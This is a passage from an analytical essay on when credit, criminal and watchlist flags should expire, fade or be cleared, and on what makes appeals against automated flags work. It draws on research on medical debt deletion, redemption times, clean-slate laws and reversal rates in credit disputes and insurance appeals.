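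In the model, the law also has to require that bad records be deleted, because no lender would voluntarily agree to ignore them. Each lender does better by using everything it knows about an applicant, even if borrowers and lenders as a group would gain from a rule against doing so. The model doesn't establish whether ten years is the right period for American bankruptcies, which the American Economic Association calls an open question in its summary of the research.

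### Deleting a flag that predicts nothing

Deleting medical debt records is a different kind of test, because the records may never have been much use to lenders. People don't usually choose to incur medical debt, and the entries are often wrong, for instance because an insurer should have paid the bill. In April 2023, the three national credit bureaus finished deleting the records of all medical debts under $500 that had gone to collection agencies.

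Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports*, compared people whose debts had been just under $500 with people whose debts had been just over it. Deletion cut the number of medical debts on the first group's reports by 61%, but the researchers detected no improvement in their credit scores, credit limits or how well they repaid over the next two years. They could rule out an average credit score rise of more than about 5.5 points in the first year.

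To find out why, they built scoring models with and without medical debts. The two kinds of model predicted defaults almost equally well, and the medical variables were about as useful as random numbers. This was also true of debts above $500. Including medical debts could still do harm, because it changed the predictions for some people, especially those with low incomes and short credit histories, about whom a model has little other information.

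The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, had expected a larger rise in credit scores. Its report *Consumer Credit and the Removal of Medical Collections from Credit Reports* found that scores rose by an average of 25 points after medical debts disappeared from people's reports between 2012 and 2020. Some of those people may have been recovering financially at the time, which would have raised their scores anyway. Scoring has also changed since then, as the widely used VantageScore stopped counting medical debts in January 2023, three months before the bureaus finished their deletion. Duarte and colleagues' comparison is more convincing about recent small debts, but for larger ones they have only their models' predictions.

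In January 2025, the CFPB issued a rule to remove all medical debt from credit reports, which would have affected about 15 million people, according to CBS News' *Federal judge reverses a CFPB rule to strip medical debt*. By July, the agency had joined the industry plaintiffs in asking a federal court in Texas to strike down the rule. The court did so, according to CFPB's *Prohibition on Creditors and Consumer Reporting Agencies Concerning Medical Information (Regulation V)* (2025). It held that the Fair Credit Reporting Act allows bureaus to report medical debts as long as the entry doesn't reveal the provider or the treatment.

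The dispute then moved to state laws. Fifteen states had passed laws against reporting medical debt, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *What CFPB's Recent FCRA Preemption Guidance Gets Wrong*. In October 2025, the CFPB declared that federal law overrides state laws on credit reporting (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB*, 2025). Orrick (2026), a law firm, describes a ruling that permanently stopped one state from enforcing its medical-debt law. The court declined to defer to the CFPB's view but reached its own conclusion that Congress had meant to prevent states from protecting consumers more strictly in this area. The ruling doesn't automatically invalidate other states' laws, but if other courts agree with it, states won't be able to make credit bureaus delete records earlier than federal law requires.

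### Europe: may a private agency remember longer than the state?

When a German court releases someone from their remaining debts, a public register shows the release for six months. SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency, used to copy these entries and keep them for three years. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a private agency may not keep such entries longer than the public register does. The release is meant to let people take part in economic life again, and a private copy that outlasts the public one defeats that purpose. SCHUFA had cut its period to six months while the case was pending.

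German courts then had to decide whether SCHUFA could keep records of debts that people had paid late but in full. In April 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne held that SCHUFA had to delete these records as soon as the debt was settled, because the public register of debtors removes an entry when the debtor proves payment. The Federal Court of Justice overturned that decision in December 2025. The records had come from creditors and not from the register, so the register's rule didn't apply to them, and a late payment can still indicate risk after the debt is settled.

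The Federal Court of Justice was willing to accept standard periods as long as they allow for individual circumstances. The industry's code of conduct sets a period of three years from settlement, or 18 months for people who paid within 100 days and have no other bad entries. The European ruling therefore stops private copies from outlasting a public record, but it doesn't give people a right to a clean report on the day they pay.

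### How far the credit evidence carries

Deletion can restore access when gatekeepers rely on a shared record. The same should be true of other flags if gatekeepers check the record each time they make a decision, as most lenders do.

The credit studies also suggest that the harm to gatekeepers from deleting a flag depends on what the flag still predicts, and for whom. Deleting small medical debts hardly hurt lenders. Old bankruptcies still helped lenders predict missed payments but were useless to employers. A single expiry date for all gatekeepers can therefore be too early for some and too late for others. To help decide whether its flags should expire, a gatekeeper could run the same test as Duarte and colleagues and measure how much worse its predictions get without the old flags.

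Lenders can run that test because they have data on millions of outcomes. Terrorist attacks are so rare that nobody could measure whether a ten-year-old listing still predicts anything, and the government doesn't let people on the no-fly list board planes, so it can't observe what they would have done. Mistakes in aviation security can also do more harm. A lender can spread the cost of deleted flags over many customers by charging slightly higher rates, but an airline can't cover the risk of a bombing by raising fares. If listings expired, officials would probably search more of the other passengers, so pooling would burden those passengers with searches instead of higher prices.

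Borrowers can also show that they are reliable while they wait for a flag to expire, as the people who gained most in Musto's data had done. But if every gatekeeper refuses someone, the flag expires without any new evidence about them. Expiry is then riskier for the gatekeeper, but it may also be the person's only way to be accepted again.

Borrowers know roughly when their flags will disappear, so Elul and Gottardi worry that deleting records makes people careless, and Musto thinks it might also encourage bankrupt people to build a good record in time for the deletion. Neither effect is likely with a secret flag, since people can't plan around a date they don't know.

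## How long should a flag last, and should it fade or lapse?

Credit law ends most bad entries on a date set in advance, whatever the borrower has done since. A flag can also fade, lapse unless someone renews it, or end because the flagged person has earned its removal.

### Four designs

Fixed expiry takes little work to run and is easy to check, because anyone can compare the date on a record with the date in the rule. But the same date applies to everyone with that kind of flag, so it will be too early for a few dangerous people and too late for many others. It also changes a person's treatment overnight without any matching change in their risk.

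Decay is gradual. The standard formula gives the flag a half-life, h, which is the time it takes to lose half its weight:

weight after t years = 2^(−t/h)

With a half-life of two years, a flag has half its weight after two years, a quarter after four and about 3% after ten. The weight never reaches zero, so a fading flag also needs an expiry date to end. If the gatekeeper can only approve or refuse, the flagged person may not notice the fading, because they stay refused until their score drops below the cutoff.

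Under review-or-lapse, the flagged person benefits when staff neglect a review, unlike on the terrorist watchlist. The weak point is renewal. If renewing a flag takes one click, staff will tend to renew everything, since they are more likely to get into trouble over a flag that lapsed than over one that stayed. If it takes real work, busy staff will let some well-founded flags lapse.

Clearance by conduct ends the flag once the person has behaved well for long enough. It's the only one of the four that depends directly on what the person does, but they need a chance to behave well where the gatekeeper can see it. A gatekeeper that refuses people outright would first have to offer them something limited, such as a small loan or a restricted account.

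Real systems mix these designs. For example, New Zealand automatically conceals a person's convictions after seven years, but only if they have had no new conviction in that time.

### A rule for the length

A gatekeeper should keep a flag only while the extra harm it prevents exceeds the cost of exclusion. Let r(t) be the chance that the flagged person, if let in, would cause the harm in the year after time t. Let H be how bad that harm is, and C the cost of shutting the person out for a year. Then the rule is:

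keep the flag while r(t) × H > C, or equally, while r(t) > C / H

Suppose a flagged person's risk starts at 8% a year, the general level is 1%, and the excess of seven percentage points halves every two years:

r(t) = 1% + 7% × 2^(−t/2)

If the harm is 50 times as bad as a year's exclusion, exclusion is justified only when the risk is above 2%. The excess risk has to fall from seven percentage points to one, which takes 2 × log₂ 7, or about 5.6 years, so the flag should last that long. If the harm is only about 22 times as bad, the cutoff is 4.5%. The excess risk then has to fall by half, so the flag should last two years.

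Small changes in how bad the harm is affect the flag's length most when the cutoff is close to the general level of risk. If the harm is 91 times as bad as a year's exclusion, the cutoff is 1.1% and the flag should last more than 12 years. At 100 times, the cutoff is 1% and the flag should never end, but it would then be just about worth excluding an average person too. So to justify a permanent flag, a gatekeeper has to show that this person's risk stays well above everyone else's, as well as that the harm would be terrible.

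The half-life matters as much as the cost ratio. If the excess halves every two years but the gatekeeper assumes it halves every four, the gatekeeper will keep the flag for 11.2 years instead of 5.6.

The rule changes slightly for jobs, because an employer who turns someone down usually hires somebody else, who also carries some risk. Refusal therefore prevents only the difference between the two people's risks. If harm is 50 times as bad as exclusion, the flag is justified only while that difference is above two percentage points, which it is for about 3.6 years.

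### If the flag was wrong from the start

In this example, someone flagged by mistake has a 1% risk from the first day, so excluding them is never worthwhile. Fixed expiry still excludes them for the full 5.6 years, like everyone else who is flagged. Decay with a cutoff does the same, though a gatekeeper that adjusts its treatment gradually, for instance through the interest rate, would treat them a little better each year.

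Review-or-lapse could clear those flagged by mistake at the first review, if the reviewer goes back to the original evidence. A reviewer who asks only whether anything has changed will find that nothing has, and may renew the mistaken flag.

Clearance by conduct can work quickly for a wrongly flagged person who gets a fair trial, since they are likely to pass it, but they still have to earn back something they should never have lost. Fenwick and colleagues distinguish forgiveness, which presupposes that someone did wrong, from exoneration, which requires correcting the record. All four designs are ways of forgiving a flag, so a wrongly flagged person also needs a way to contest it.

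### How fast risk falls

The best evidence on how risk falls comes from criminology. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, asked how long someone with a record must stay out of trouble before the record stops mattering. The National Institute of Justice's *'Redemption' in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009) explains their method. They followed the records of 88,000 people whose first arrest was in New York State in 1980 for 25 years. For each year, they calculated the hazard rate, the chance that someone who had not been rearrested until then would be arrested that year. The "redemption time" is how long this rate takes to fall to the arrest rate of people of the same age in the general population.

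For 18-year-olds, the redemption time was 7.7 years after an arrest for robbery, 4.3 years after aggravated assault and 3.8 years after burglary. It was longer for younger offenders. After a robbery arrest, it was 8.5 years for 16-year-olds and 4.4 years for 20-year-olds.

The general population is a lenient benchmark because it includes everyone else with a record. At the redemption time, the annual risk of arrest was around 10%. Blumstein and Nakamura (2012), in *Extension of Current Estimates of Redemption Times*, therefore added a stricter cutoff of 3%, close to the risk for people who have never had an arrest. They also tested whether the results held for New Yorkers first arrested in 1985 and 1990, and for people in Florida and Illinois. The New York results for the three years were within about two years of each other. The table gives the three-state averages for people convicted after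 an arrest at 19 or 20, with the range across states in brackets:

| Type of first offence | Years until annual risk is below 10% | Years until annual risk is below 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Violent | 5.7 (4.7–7.0) | 13.7 (12.3–15.0) |
| Property | 3.5 (2.9–3.8) | 9.2 (8.0–11.3) |
| Drugs | 3.6 (3.5–3.7) | 11.2 (7.6–14.1) |

As in the invented example, the choice of cutoff changes the answer more than almost anything else. For property and drug offences, a stricter employer would wait roughly three times as long as a more tolerant one. The stricter employer's wait may also be somewhat too long, because Blumstein and Nakamura counted people as redeemed only when the upper end of the margin of error had dropped below the cutoff, and small samples have wide margins.

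In Dutch conviction records, Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland (2011) similarly found that young first offenders came to resemble people without convictions after about ten years, and older offenders considerably sooner.

Critics have objected to the benchmark. DeWitt, Bushway and colleagues, in *Redeemed Compared to Whom?*, studied people with provisional job offers and found that many of those without any record would fail the standards drawn from this research. An employer that applies a strict cutoff only to people with records therefore holds them to a standard it doesn't apply to the rest of its staff.

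There is also a problem with when gatekeepers measure risk. *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues, 2022) argues that a background check should estimate a person's risk on the day of the check, not at their last contact with the justice system. Bureau of Justice Statistics figures show how much this matters. Of the prisoners released by 30 states in 2005, 83% were arrested again within nine years. Of those with no arrest in the first three years, 47% were arrested in the next six. Of those with no arrest in the first six years, the figures imply that only about 19% were arrested in the last three.

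Individual estimates may eventually replace averages like these. In *Safe to Hire*, Chase, Bushway and colleagues (2026) used records from seven states between 1992 and 2021 to model job candidates' risk. Their model outperformed some existing screening approaches, but they found that problems of fairness and practical use remain.

### What a clean period proves

The average risk among flagged people who stay clean can fall over time even if nobody changes. Suppose half of a flagged group has a 20% chance of offending each year and the other half 2%, so the average is 11%. The riskier people tend to offend sooner, so those still clean are increasingly the low-risk ones. Their average risk is 6.8% after five years and 4.1% after ten. It hardly matters to a gatekeeper whether people reformed or were low-risk all along, because the clean years are good evidence of lower risk in both cases.

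Years without an offence are evidence only because the person could have offended during that time. The people in the New York study were mostly free to commit crimes, and the police could arrest them if they did. People on the no-fly list can't show how they would behave on a plane, so a gatekeeper shouldn't copy a half-life from criminology for such a system.

Waiting for a flag to expire isn't much of a loophole for many risks, because the offender has to stop offending in the meantime. A robber, for example, would have to go seven years without committing a robbery. It's a more serious problem when the offender gives up nothing by waiting, as when a fraudster with ten accounts leaves the flagged one idle and uses the other nine. In such cases, the expiry period should count only time when the account was in normal use, and a new offence should revive the old flag.

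Some risks also fade slowly or not at all. The released prisoners who had stayed clean for six years still had about a 7% annual risk of arrest, well above Blumstein and Nakamura's stricter cutoff. In the invented example, a half-life of ten years instead of two would extend the flag from 5.6 years to 28. If the risk levels off above the cutoff, the keep-or-drop rule gives no end date. Review-or-lapse suits these cases best because it lets a flag last as long as someone can give good reasons for it.

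### Clearing on request and clearing automatically

Michigan has long let people ask a court to set aside a conviction, which is usually called expungement even though the police keep a non-public copy of the record. In *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, Prescott and Starr (2020) found that only 6.5% of people obtained it within five years of becoming eligible. Those who did had very low rates of later crime, which compared favourably with the general population's. Within a year, their wages were more than 22% higher than their earlier wage trend predicted, mostly because unemployed people found jobs and people with very little work found steadier or better-paid work.

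These are impressive results, but the 6.5% had all gone to the trouble of applying, and a court had approved their applications. People may also apply just as they start looking for work, in which case some of the rise in wages would have happened anyway.

Thirteen states and the District of Columbia have passed "clean slate" laws since 2018, according to Brookings' *Clean slate laws boost the economy and public safety*. These laws clear many records without anyone having to apply. Michigan's automatic system started in April 2023. Detroit Future City's *Michigan's Automatic Expungement Program Assessment* (2025) reports that within two years the system had cleared nearly 1.5 million convictions for 953,346 people, 292,910 of whom ended up with a completely clean record.

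No petition system has come close to that. But automatic clearing comes later and covers fewer offences. Michigan's software clears a felony after ten years and a misdemeanour after seven, while people who petition wait three, five or seven years. It also skips any conviction that lacks an offence code, and 234,515 convictions in the state database had none. A newer conviction without a code can also stop the software from clearing older ones. Staff still had to reconcile police and prison data for about 64,000 felonies. Some courts still show convictions that the police have cleared, and nobody notifies the person, who can pay $10 to look up their own record.

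The evidence that clearing criminal records helps people find work is disappointing. *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2024) linked criminal records in four jurisdictions to tax records. For jobs paying less than $75,000, federal law bars background checks from including charges more than seven years old that didn't lead to a conviction. Employment didn't rise when these charges dropped off background checks. It also didn't rise in Maryland, where the limit covers convictions too, or in Pennsylvania after the state automatically sealed charges that didn't lead to a conviction, even when the charges were only about 18 months old. The Pennsylvania result is the weakest because the sealing overlapped with the start of the pandemic.

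The exception was gig work through online platforms, such as ride-hail driving. The share of people doing it more than doubled at the seven-year mark, from 0.3% to about 0.7%. These platforms check criminal records but generally don't check employment history. But the increase was just as large for convictions in states that let background-check companies keep reporting them after seven years, so some platforms may apply their own seven-year limit.

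Agan and colleagues suspect that the damage happens early, when someone with a new charge loses work and is left with a gap on their CV that still puts off employers after the charge has disappeared. Employers may also care less about old records. If early damage is the main reason, Michigan's ten-year wait is a serious flaw, and shortening it would do more good than perfecting the software. But the Pennsylvania result suggests that even 18 months may be too late.

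*The Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (Agan, Garin and Koustas, 2024) directly compares relief by petition with automatic relief in San Joaquin County, California, where officials downgraded old felonies to misdemeanours in a nearly random order. People who had probably asked for the change were more likely to find work afterwards, but the larger group who got it without asking were not. An earlier version, *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2023), adds that telling some of the second group about the change made no difference. This strongly suggests that much of the benefit in studies of petitioners comes from who applies. A downgraded felony is still a conviction, though, so full clearing might do more.

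*Leaving the Past Behind* (Dasgupta, Ghimire and Plum, 2025) found that automatically concealing records in New Zealand didn't affect whether people had jobs, but raised the monthly earnings of those who did by 2%. A campaign group's survey was more positive. In the Clean Slate Initiative's *New Survey Confirms Impact of Clean Slate Policies*, 42% of people with automatically sealed records reported improvements in work and personal finances. But the survey doesn't show how many would have done as well with their records still visible.

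Automatic clearing reaches far more people than petitions do, but on average it helps each of them much less than the studies of petitioners seem to suggest. Petitions leave out most of the people who qualify, so this isn't a reason to go back to them. The gig-work result suggests that clearing works better when the flag is the main thing keeping someone out, which may be true more often of a closed account or a refused prescription than of an ordinary job.

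### Can a model relearn a deleted flag?

An automated system can also use a CV gap as a proxy for a deleted flag. Suppose 10% of applicants had a flag, and 60% of them have a long gap in their work history, compared with 10% of everyone else. After the flag is deleted, an applicant with a gap still has a 40% chance of having had a flag, compared with about 5% for an applicant without a gap. A model trained to predict the same outcomes as before will probably give more weight to gaps. It will then recover part of the deleted information, but it will also mark down applicants with gaps who never had a flag, and they make up 60% of all applicants with gaps.

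Old training data can have the same effect. Deleting a database entry doesn't change a model already trained on it. Retraining won't help either if the model learns from past decisions, because the old refusals are still in the data as examples of what to do. Fenwick and colleagues add that a conclusion drawn from a record, such as "high risk", can stay in a profile or feed later models for as long as the record itself would have lasted. They want institutions that build one score on another to check what the earlier score was based on.

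Gatekeepers don't always recover the information lost when a flag is removed. In the American bankruptcy studies, credit scores understated former bankrupts' risk after the flag was gone, so the scoring formulas had evidently not recovered all of that information from the rest of the file. Agan and colleagues likewise doubt that employers finding old records online explains their results, because a large majority of employers would have to be searching for them.

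A gatekeeper can test whether deleted flags can still be inferred from the remaining data by training a second model to guess them. If the guesses are good, the deletion may have achieved little, and the gatekeeper should check whether people who used to have the flag are still refused more often than others who turned out to be equally safe. This test is possible only if somebody has kept a list of who had the flag.

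### Keeping the record but ending its use

Fenwick and colleagues argued in October 2026 that an institution may have good reasons to keep a record without being entitled to use it in every later decision. The law could, for example, leave a conviction in an archive but forbid its use in decisions about housing. Archives matter because researchers use them. Blumstein and Nakamura needed the 25 years of records that New York had kept to show that old records lose their value.

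The argument draws on Hegel's idea that it is wrong to treat a deed as the whole truth about the person who did it, and on Hannah Arendt's idea that people couldn't act freely if one deed determined everything that happened to them afterwards. Its conclusion is that people have a "right to remain unfinished", which consists of four narrower rights that closely match the four designs. The first is that old records should lose weight over time, and the second is that institutions should stop using them in certain decisions after a set period. The third is that risk classifications should end unless someone produces them afresh. The fourth is that people should be able to ask for a new assessment based on how they have lived since, even if the old one was correct when it was made. This right guarantees a reconsideration but not a favourable result.

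They offer no numbers and say that no single formula could fit every offence and setting. The keep-or-drop rule can supply some of those numbers where someone has measured how quickly the risk falls. It also supports their view that one record should have different time limits for different uses, because the consequences of a mistake differ between a school and a construction firm.

In practice, people can misuse an archive. Michigan's courts have kept displaying convictions that the police had cleared, and staff at the Dutch tax authority copied fraud signals into their own spreadsheets. Deletion at least limits what a later official can look up. If an institution keeps the record, it needs to control and log every access to it, so that an outsider can check whether the old flag is still affecting decisions.

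## What does a working appeal need, and whom does it reach?

Someone flagged by mistake shouldn't have to wait for the flag to expire, but even good evidence may not get it removed sooner. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, had her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit report, which had lowered her credit score by about 85 points. ProPublica (2026) reports that she disputed the debt twice with the three national credit bureaus and then complained to the CFPB, the federal regulator. All three bureaus answered that they had verified the debt as hers. In December 2025 she wrote again, enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she didn't owe the money. TransUnion replied on a postcard that it didn't believe the request had come from her. She sued all three bureaus in January.

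### From notice to remedy

An appeal starts with notice, because nobody can challenge a flag they don't know about. Most people in the Dutch tax authority's fraud database weren't told they were in it, so they couldn't object. The other parts are reasons, access to the evidence, an independent forum, a standard for success, a deadline and a remedy. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes five ways a challenge to an automated decision can fail, and each corresponds to a missing part.

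If the gatekeeper gives no reasons, which Stewart calls opacity, the person has to guess what to dispute. If it gives reasons but no evidence, the person can understand the decision but not check it. Someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73, for instance, can't tell whether the gatekeeper used the right data or how it scored similar people.

A person with evidence also needs somewhere to take it. Patients refused medicine because of a Narx Score can get the data behind it but have no good place to appeal. An appeal doesn't help much if the reviewer relies on the accuser's word. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax, the company handled about 765,000 credit disputes a month. It sent most of them to the lender or debt collector that had supplied the entry, and nearly always accepted the answer without review, even when the person's documents contradicted it.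 Equifax settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The forum also needs a standard, so that people know what they have to prove. Equifax accepted only certain documents as proof, but it didn't publish the list or tell people why it had rejected their documents.

Stewart has no separate category for delay, although a late decision can be worthless to someone who needs a mortgage or medicine now. US credit law gives a bureau 30 days to investigate a dispute, or 45 if the person sends more information in the meantime. The last part is the remedy, because without one a bureau may accept that an entry is wrong and still leave it in the file.

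### Contesting a decision or adapting to it

Whether it makes sense to contest a refusal or seek recourse depends on whether the refusal was right. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) uses lending as an example. Suppose a bank turns down an applicant because it expects them to default. If the bank is right, recourse, such as paying off other debts, changes the applicant's chance of repaying as well as the decision. If the applicant would have repaid anyway, only the decision needs to change.

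Huang and Grote (2026) add in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that recourse is cooperative. The applicant accepts the decision and wants advice, which the gatekeeper can give without admitting anything. When the applicant contests the decision, the two are opponents, because the gatekeeper may lose trust or money if the applicant proves a mistake. The information needed also differs. Recourse advice has to be about things a person can change, such as savings, whereas evidence of discrimination is usually about things they can't, such as race or age.

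A gatekeeper that offers only recourse leaves wrongly flagged people to adapt to its mistake. The obvious advice for Sheppard would have been to pay off her ex-husband's loan.

### Why an explanation isn't enough

The standard automated explanation is a counterfactual, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". It's easy to produce and understand, but many such statements can be true of the same decision. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom the model would have accepted if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. An employer could truthfully mention the experience and leave out race, which Huang and Grote call explanation hacking, a term they borrow. A full check for discrimination would also have to cover combinations of traits, since a model might favour white men without favouring men or white people in general. The number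 of combinations grows from seven with three traits to 1,023 with ten.

An explanation can also expose a mistake without showing that it affected the person complaining. Suppose a woman learns that, for applicants much like her, asking for a bigger loan raises the chance of approval. This looks wrong, so the model is probably misjudging somebody. But nearly every model does, and the decision about her may still be right. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when the person is right about what looks wrong, three common explanation methods can establish only that there is an error "somewhere" nearby.

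They then identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a gatekeeper by its own standards. The simplest is proof that the data were wrong, if correcting them would change the model's decision. Sheppard's loan may well be an example. Another is relevant information the model never considered. For example, a cancer patient's diagnosis explains why she has so many prescribers, and a gatekeeper should base its decision on all the information it has.

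The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start a model's training. Suppose a lender trains its model 100 times, varying only those choices, and 65 versions refuse an applicant while 35 approve her. Whichever answer is right, a version picked at random had at least a 35% chance of being wrong. This is a good reason for someone to review her case, but it doesn't show that the refusal was a mistake, because the 65 may be right.

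To find such evidence, people need to see their data and test the model. Stewart, Freiesleben and colleagues, and Huang and Grote all propose letting them run the model a limited number of times with altered inputs. In Stewart's example, hiring software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the cutoff of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to reverse a decision, and Maria's test would surely be enough to start a review.

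Stewart also studied the effect of evidence in 168 legal and regulatory cases about automated decisions. Of these, 120 had ended. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 ended cases where they had obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they had none. In four cases the organisation had explained its decision in detail but the challengers had no evidence, and all four challenges failed.

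These numbers don't show that evidence wins cases. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong. Stewart accepts that such selection almost certainly explains the pattern. The coding may also exaggerate the pattern. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is probably easier for people with strong cases.

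### Few people appeal

The main evidence on credit disputes comes from a study released by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2013. Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports* (2013) says that 1,001 volunteers reviewed their credit reports from the three bureaus with help from a study associate. The researchers encouraged them to dispute any errors that could affect their credit, then had their scores recalculated and compared the reports before and after. According to Claims Journal (2013), 26% of the volunteers found a mistake and 21% got a report changed. For about 5%, the change was big enough to affect how risky a lender would consider them.

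So about four in five people who found a mistake got something changed. But they had help, so the study can't show how many would have disputed anything without it. A change also doesn't prove the entry was wrong, because a bureau must delete entries it can't verify.

The FTC later surveyed 121 of the volunteers with an unresolved dispute. Thirty-seven now accepted that the entry was correct. The other 84 still thought at least part of it was wrong, and half of them planned to give up.

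Health insurance offers much larger numbers. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US health programme mainly for people over 65, and its insurers require doctors to get approval for many treatments in advance. A denial applies to a treatment, whereas a risk flag applies to a person, but the patient faces the same choice of whether to appeal. In 2024, insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, and patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF. Insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials at least in part. That is about 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all denials, while some 3.6 million denials were not appealed.

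Not every reversal means the insurer made a mistake, because some doctors may have left out paperwork and supplied it on appeal. Reversal rates also vary by insurer, from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene.

The latest figures, for 2025, cover only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that these insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal Affordable Care Act marketplace. The Medicare Advantage figure is lower than the 2024 figure, but KFF calculated the two differently, so the rate may not have fallen. Insurers didn't have to report how many denials people had appealed.

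One possible reason for the gap between the programmes is that when a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. An insurer that expects this check has a reason to look carefully the first time.

Oversight may have a similar effect on credit bureaus. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints sent through the CFPB in the customer's favour in 2024 but under 1% in 2025, when the agency was cutting back enforcement. TransUnion's rate had fallen by about half by October 2025. Equifax's rate showed no similar drop. Equifax had just agreed to a binding order to fix its dispute process, though the order didn't specifically cover these complaints. The bureaus say many complaints are illegitimate, but if that fully explained the declines, Equifax's rate should have fallen too.

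There is much less evidence about which people appeal. Insurers report Medicare Advantage appeals only as totals for each contract, so the data can't show whether poorer or less educated patients appeal less often. That seems likely, since appeals take time and paperwork. In Stewart's sample, government agencies or well-funded public-interest groups backed 85 of the 120 cases that had ended, so few people seem to get that far on their own.

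It is also unclear whether a chance to appeal makes people trust automated decisions more. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people are more likely to accept such decisions if they can get a credible second look. Abiri draws on research in which people accepted even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities gave them reasons they could understand. But the argument is theoretical, and Abiri doesn't test it on people with automated flags. Trust would also be an incomplete measure of an appeal, because people might trust a polite process that rarely corrects anything.

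### Why the reversal rate misleads

The reversal rate is the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose a gatekeeper flags 1,000 people, 300 of them wrongly. Suppose also that 10% of the wrongly flagged people appeal, as do 2% of the correctly flagged. Reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong flags they see and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong flags | Right flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
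| Appeals | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| Reversals | 24 | 1.4 | 25.4 |

reversal rate = 25.4 / 44 ≈ 58%

wrong flags that stand = (300 − 24) / 300 = 92%

Only 30% of the flags are wrong, and appeals leave 276 of those 300 wrong flags in place. The 58% might therefore mislead a critic into thinking that most flags are wrong, or lead the gatekeeper to overstate how well appeals fix mistakes.

A much better system could produce the same figure. If only 30 of the 1,000 flags were wrong, and all 30 people affected appealed along with 14 others, the same reviewers would again reverse 58% of the appeals, but only six wrong flags would remain.

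In the original example, making it easier to appeal would help far more than improving the review. Even if reviewers caught every wrong flag that reached them, 90% of the wrong flags would remain. If half of the wrongly flagged people appealed, the original, imperfect reviewers would correct 120 flags, and 60% of the wrong flags would remain.

To find out how many wrong flags remain, a gatekeeper has to check some that nobody appealed. In the example, 270 of the 956 unappealed flags are wrong, so a careful review of 100 picked at random would find about 28. The Medicare Advantage figures include no such check. If a fifth of the unappealed denials in 2024 were wrong, there would be more than 700,000 wrong denials among them, nearly twice as many as insurers reversed.

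### When others have copied the flag

A successful appeal corrects only one record unless someone passes the correction on. If a company investigates a disputed entry it supplied and finds it wrong, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to tell every national bureau to which it sent the entry. People can also have a bureau notify employers who received the report in the past two years and anyone else who received it in the past six months, but they have to ask and name the recipients. The Act doesn't make a lender reopen an application it has already refused.

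The rules also allow an entry to remain at other bureaus after one bureau deletes it because the supplier didn't answer in time. In that case, the supplier hasn't found a mistake, so it has no correction to pass on. Corrections can also differ between bureaus for other reasons. ProPublica describes a Texan who complained about a fraudulent account on their credit report and got relief from Equifax, but not from TransUnion or Experian.

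Deleted entries can come back, too. A bureau may restore one only if the supplier certifies that it is complete and accurate, and must tell the person in writing within five business days. The FTC's follow-up found that negative entries had reappeared in two cases, about 1% of the roughly 200 volunteers whose reports had changed. With so small a group, the true rate could easily have been three times as high.

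The CFPB's order against Equifax describes how deleted entries could return. Equifax usually hid a deleted entry but kept a trace of it, so that its software would block the entry if the supplier sent it again. Sometimes it erased the trace as well, and the software could no longer recognize the entry. The software also required a nearly exact match, so if a lender sold a debt to a collector, the collector's report of the same debt could get through as a new entry. When people complained that a deleted entry had returned, Equifax typically handled the complaint as a new dispute.

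The CFPB doesn't say how often deleted entries return, but even a low rate would matter. If a fifth of Equifax's 765,000 monthly disputes led to a deletion, and 1% of the deleted entries came back, about 1,500 entries would return each month.

The CFPB's lawsuit against Experian alleges a similar fault. It claims that Experian restored deleted entries because it failed to match them when they arrived from a new supplier (CFPB, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*). Experian denies the allegations. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) notes that the agency dismissed six other credit-reporting cases but kept this one going.

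### Fraud, floods and cost

Gatekeepers have reason to limit appeals, because detailed reasons for a refusal can teach a fraudster what to change next time. Stewart proposes allowing 50 tests of the model per refusal and, in fraud detection and national security, giving access only to a licensed representative who acts for the person. Someone refused on 100 accounts would get 5,000 tests, so the representative looks like the better safeguard. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such cases open, because their argument assumes that the person and the gatekeeper both want the right decision.

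A summary of the evidence may also be enough, as it seems to have been for Tarhuni, who got off the no-fly list.

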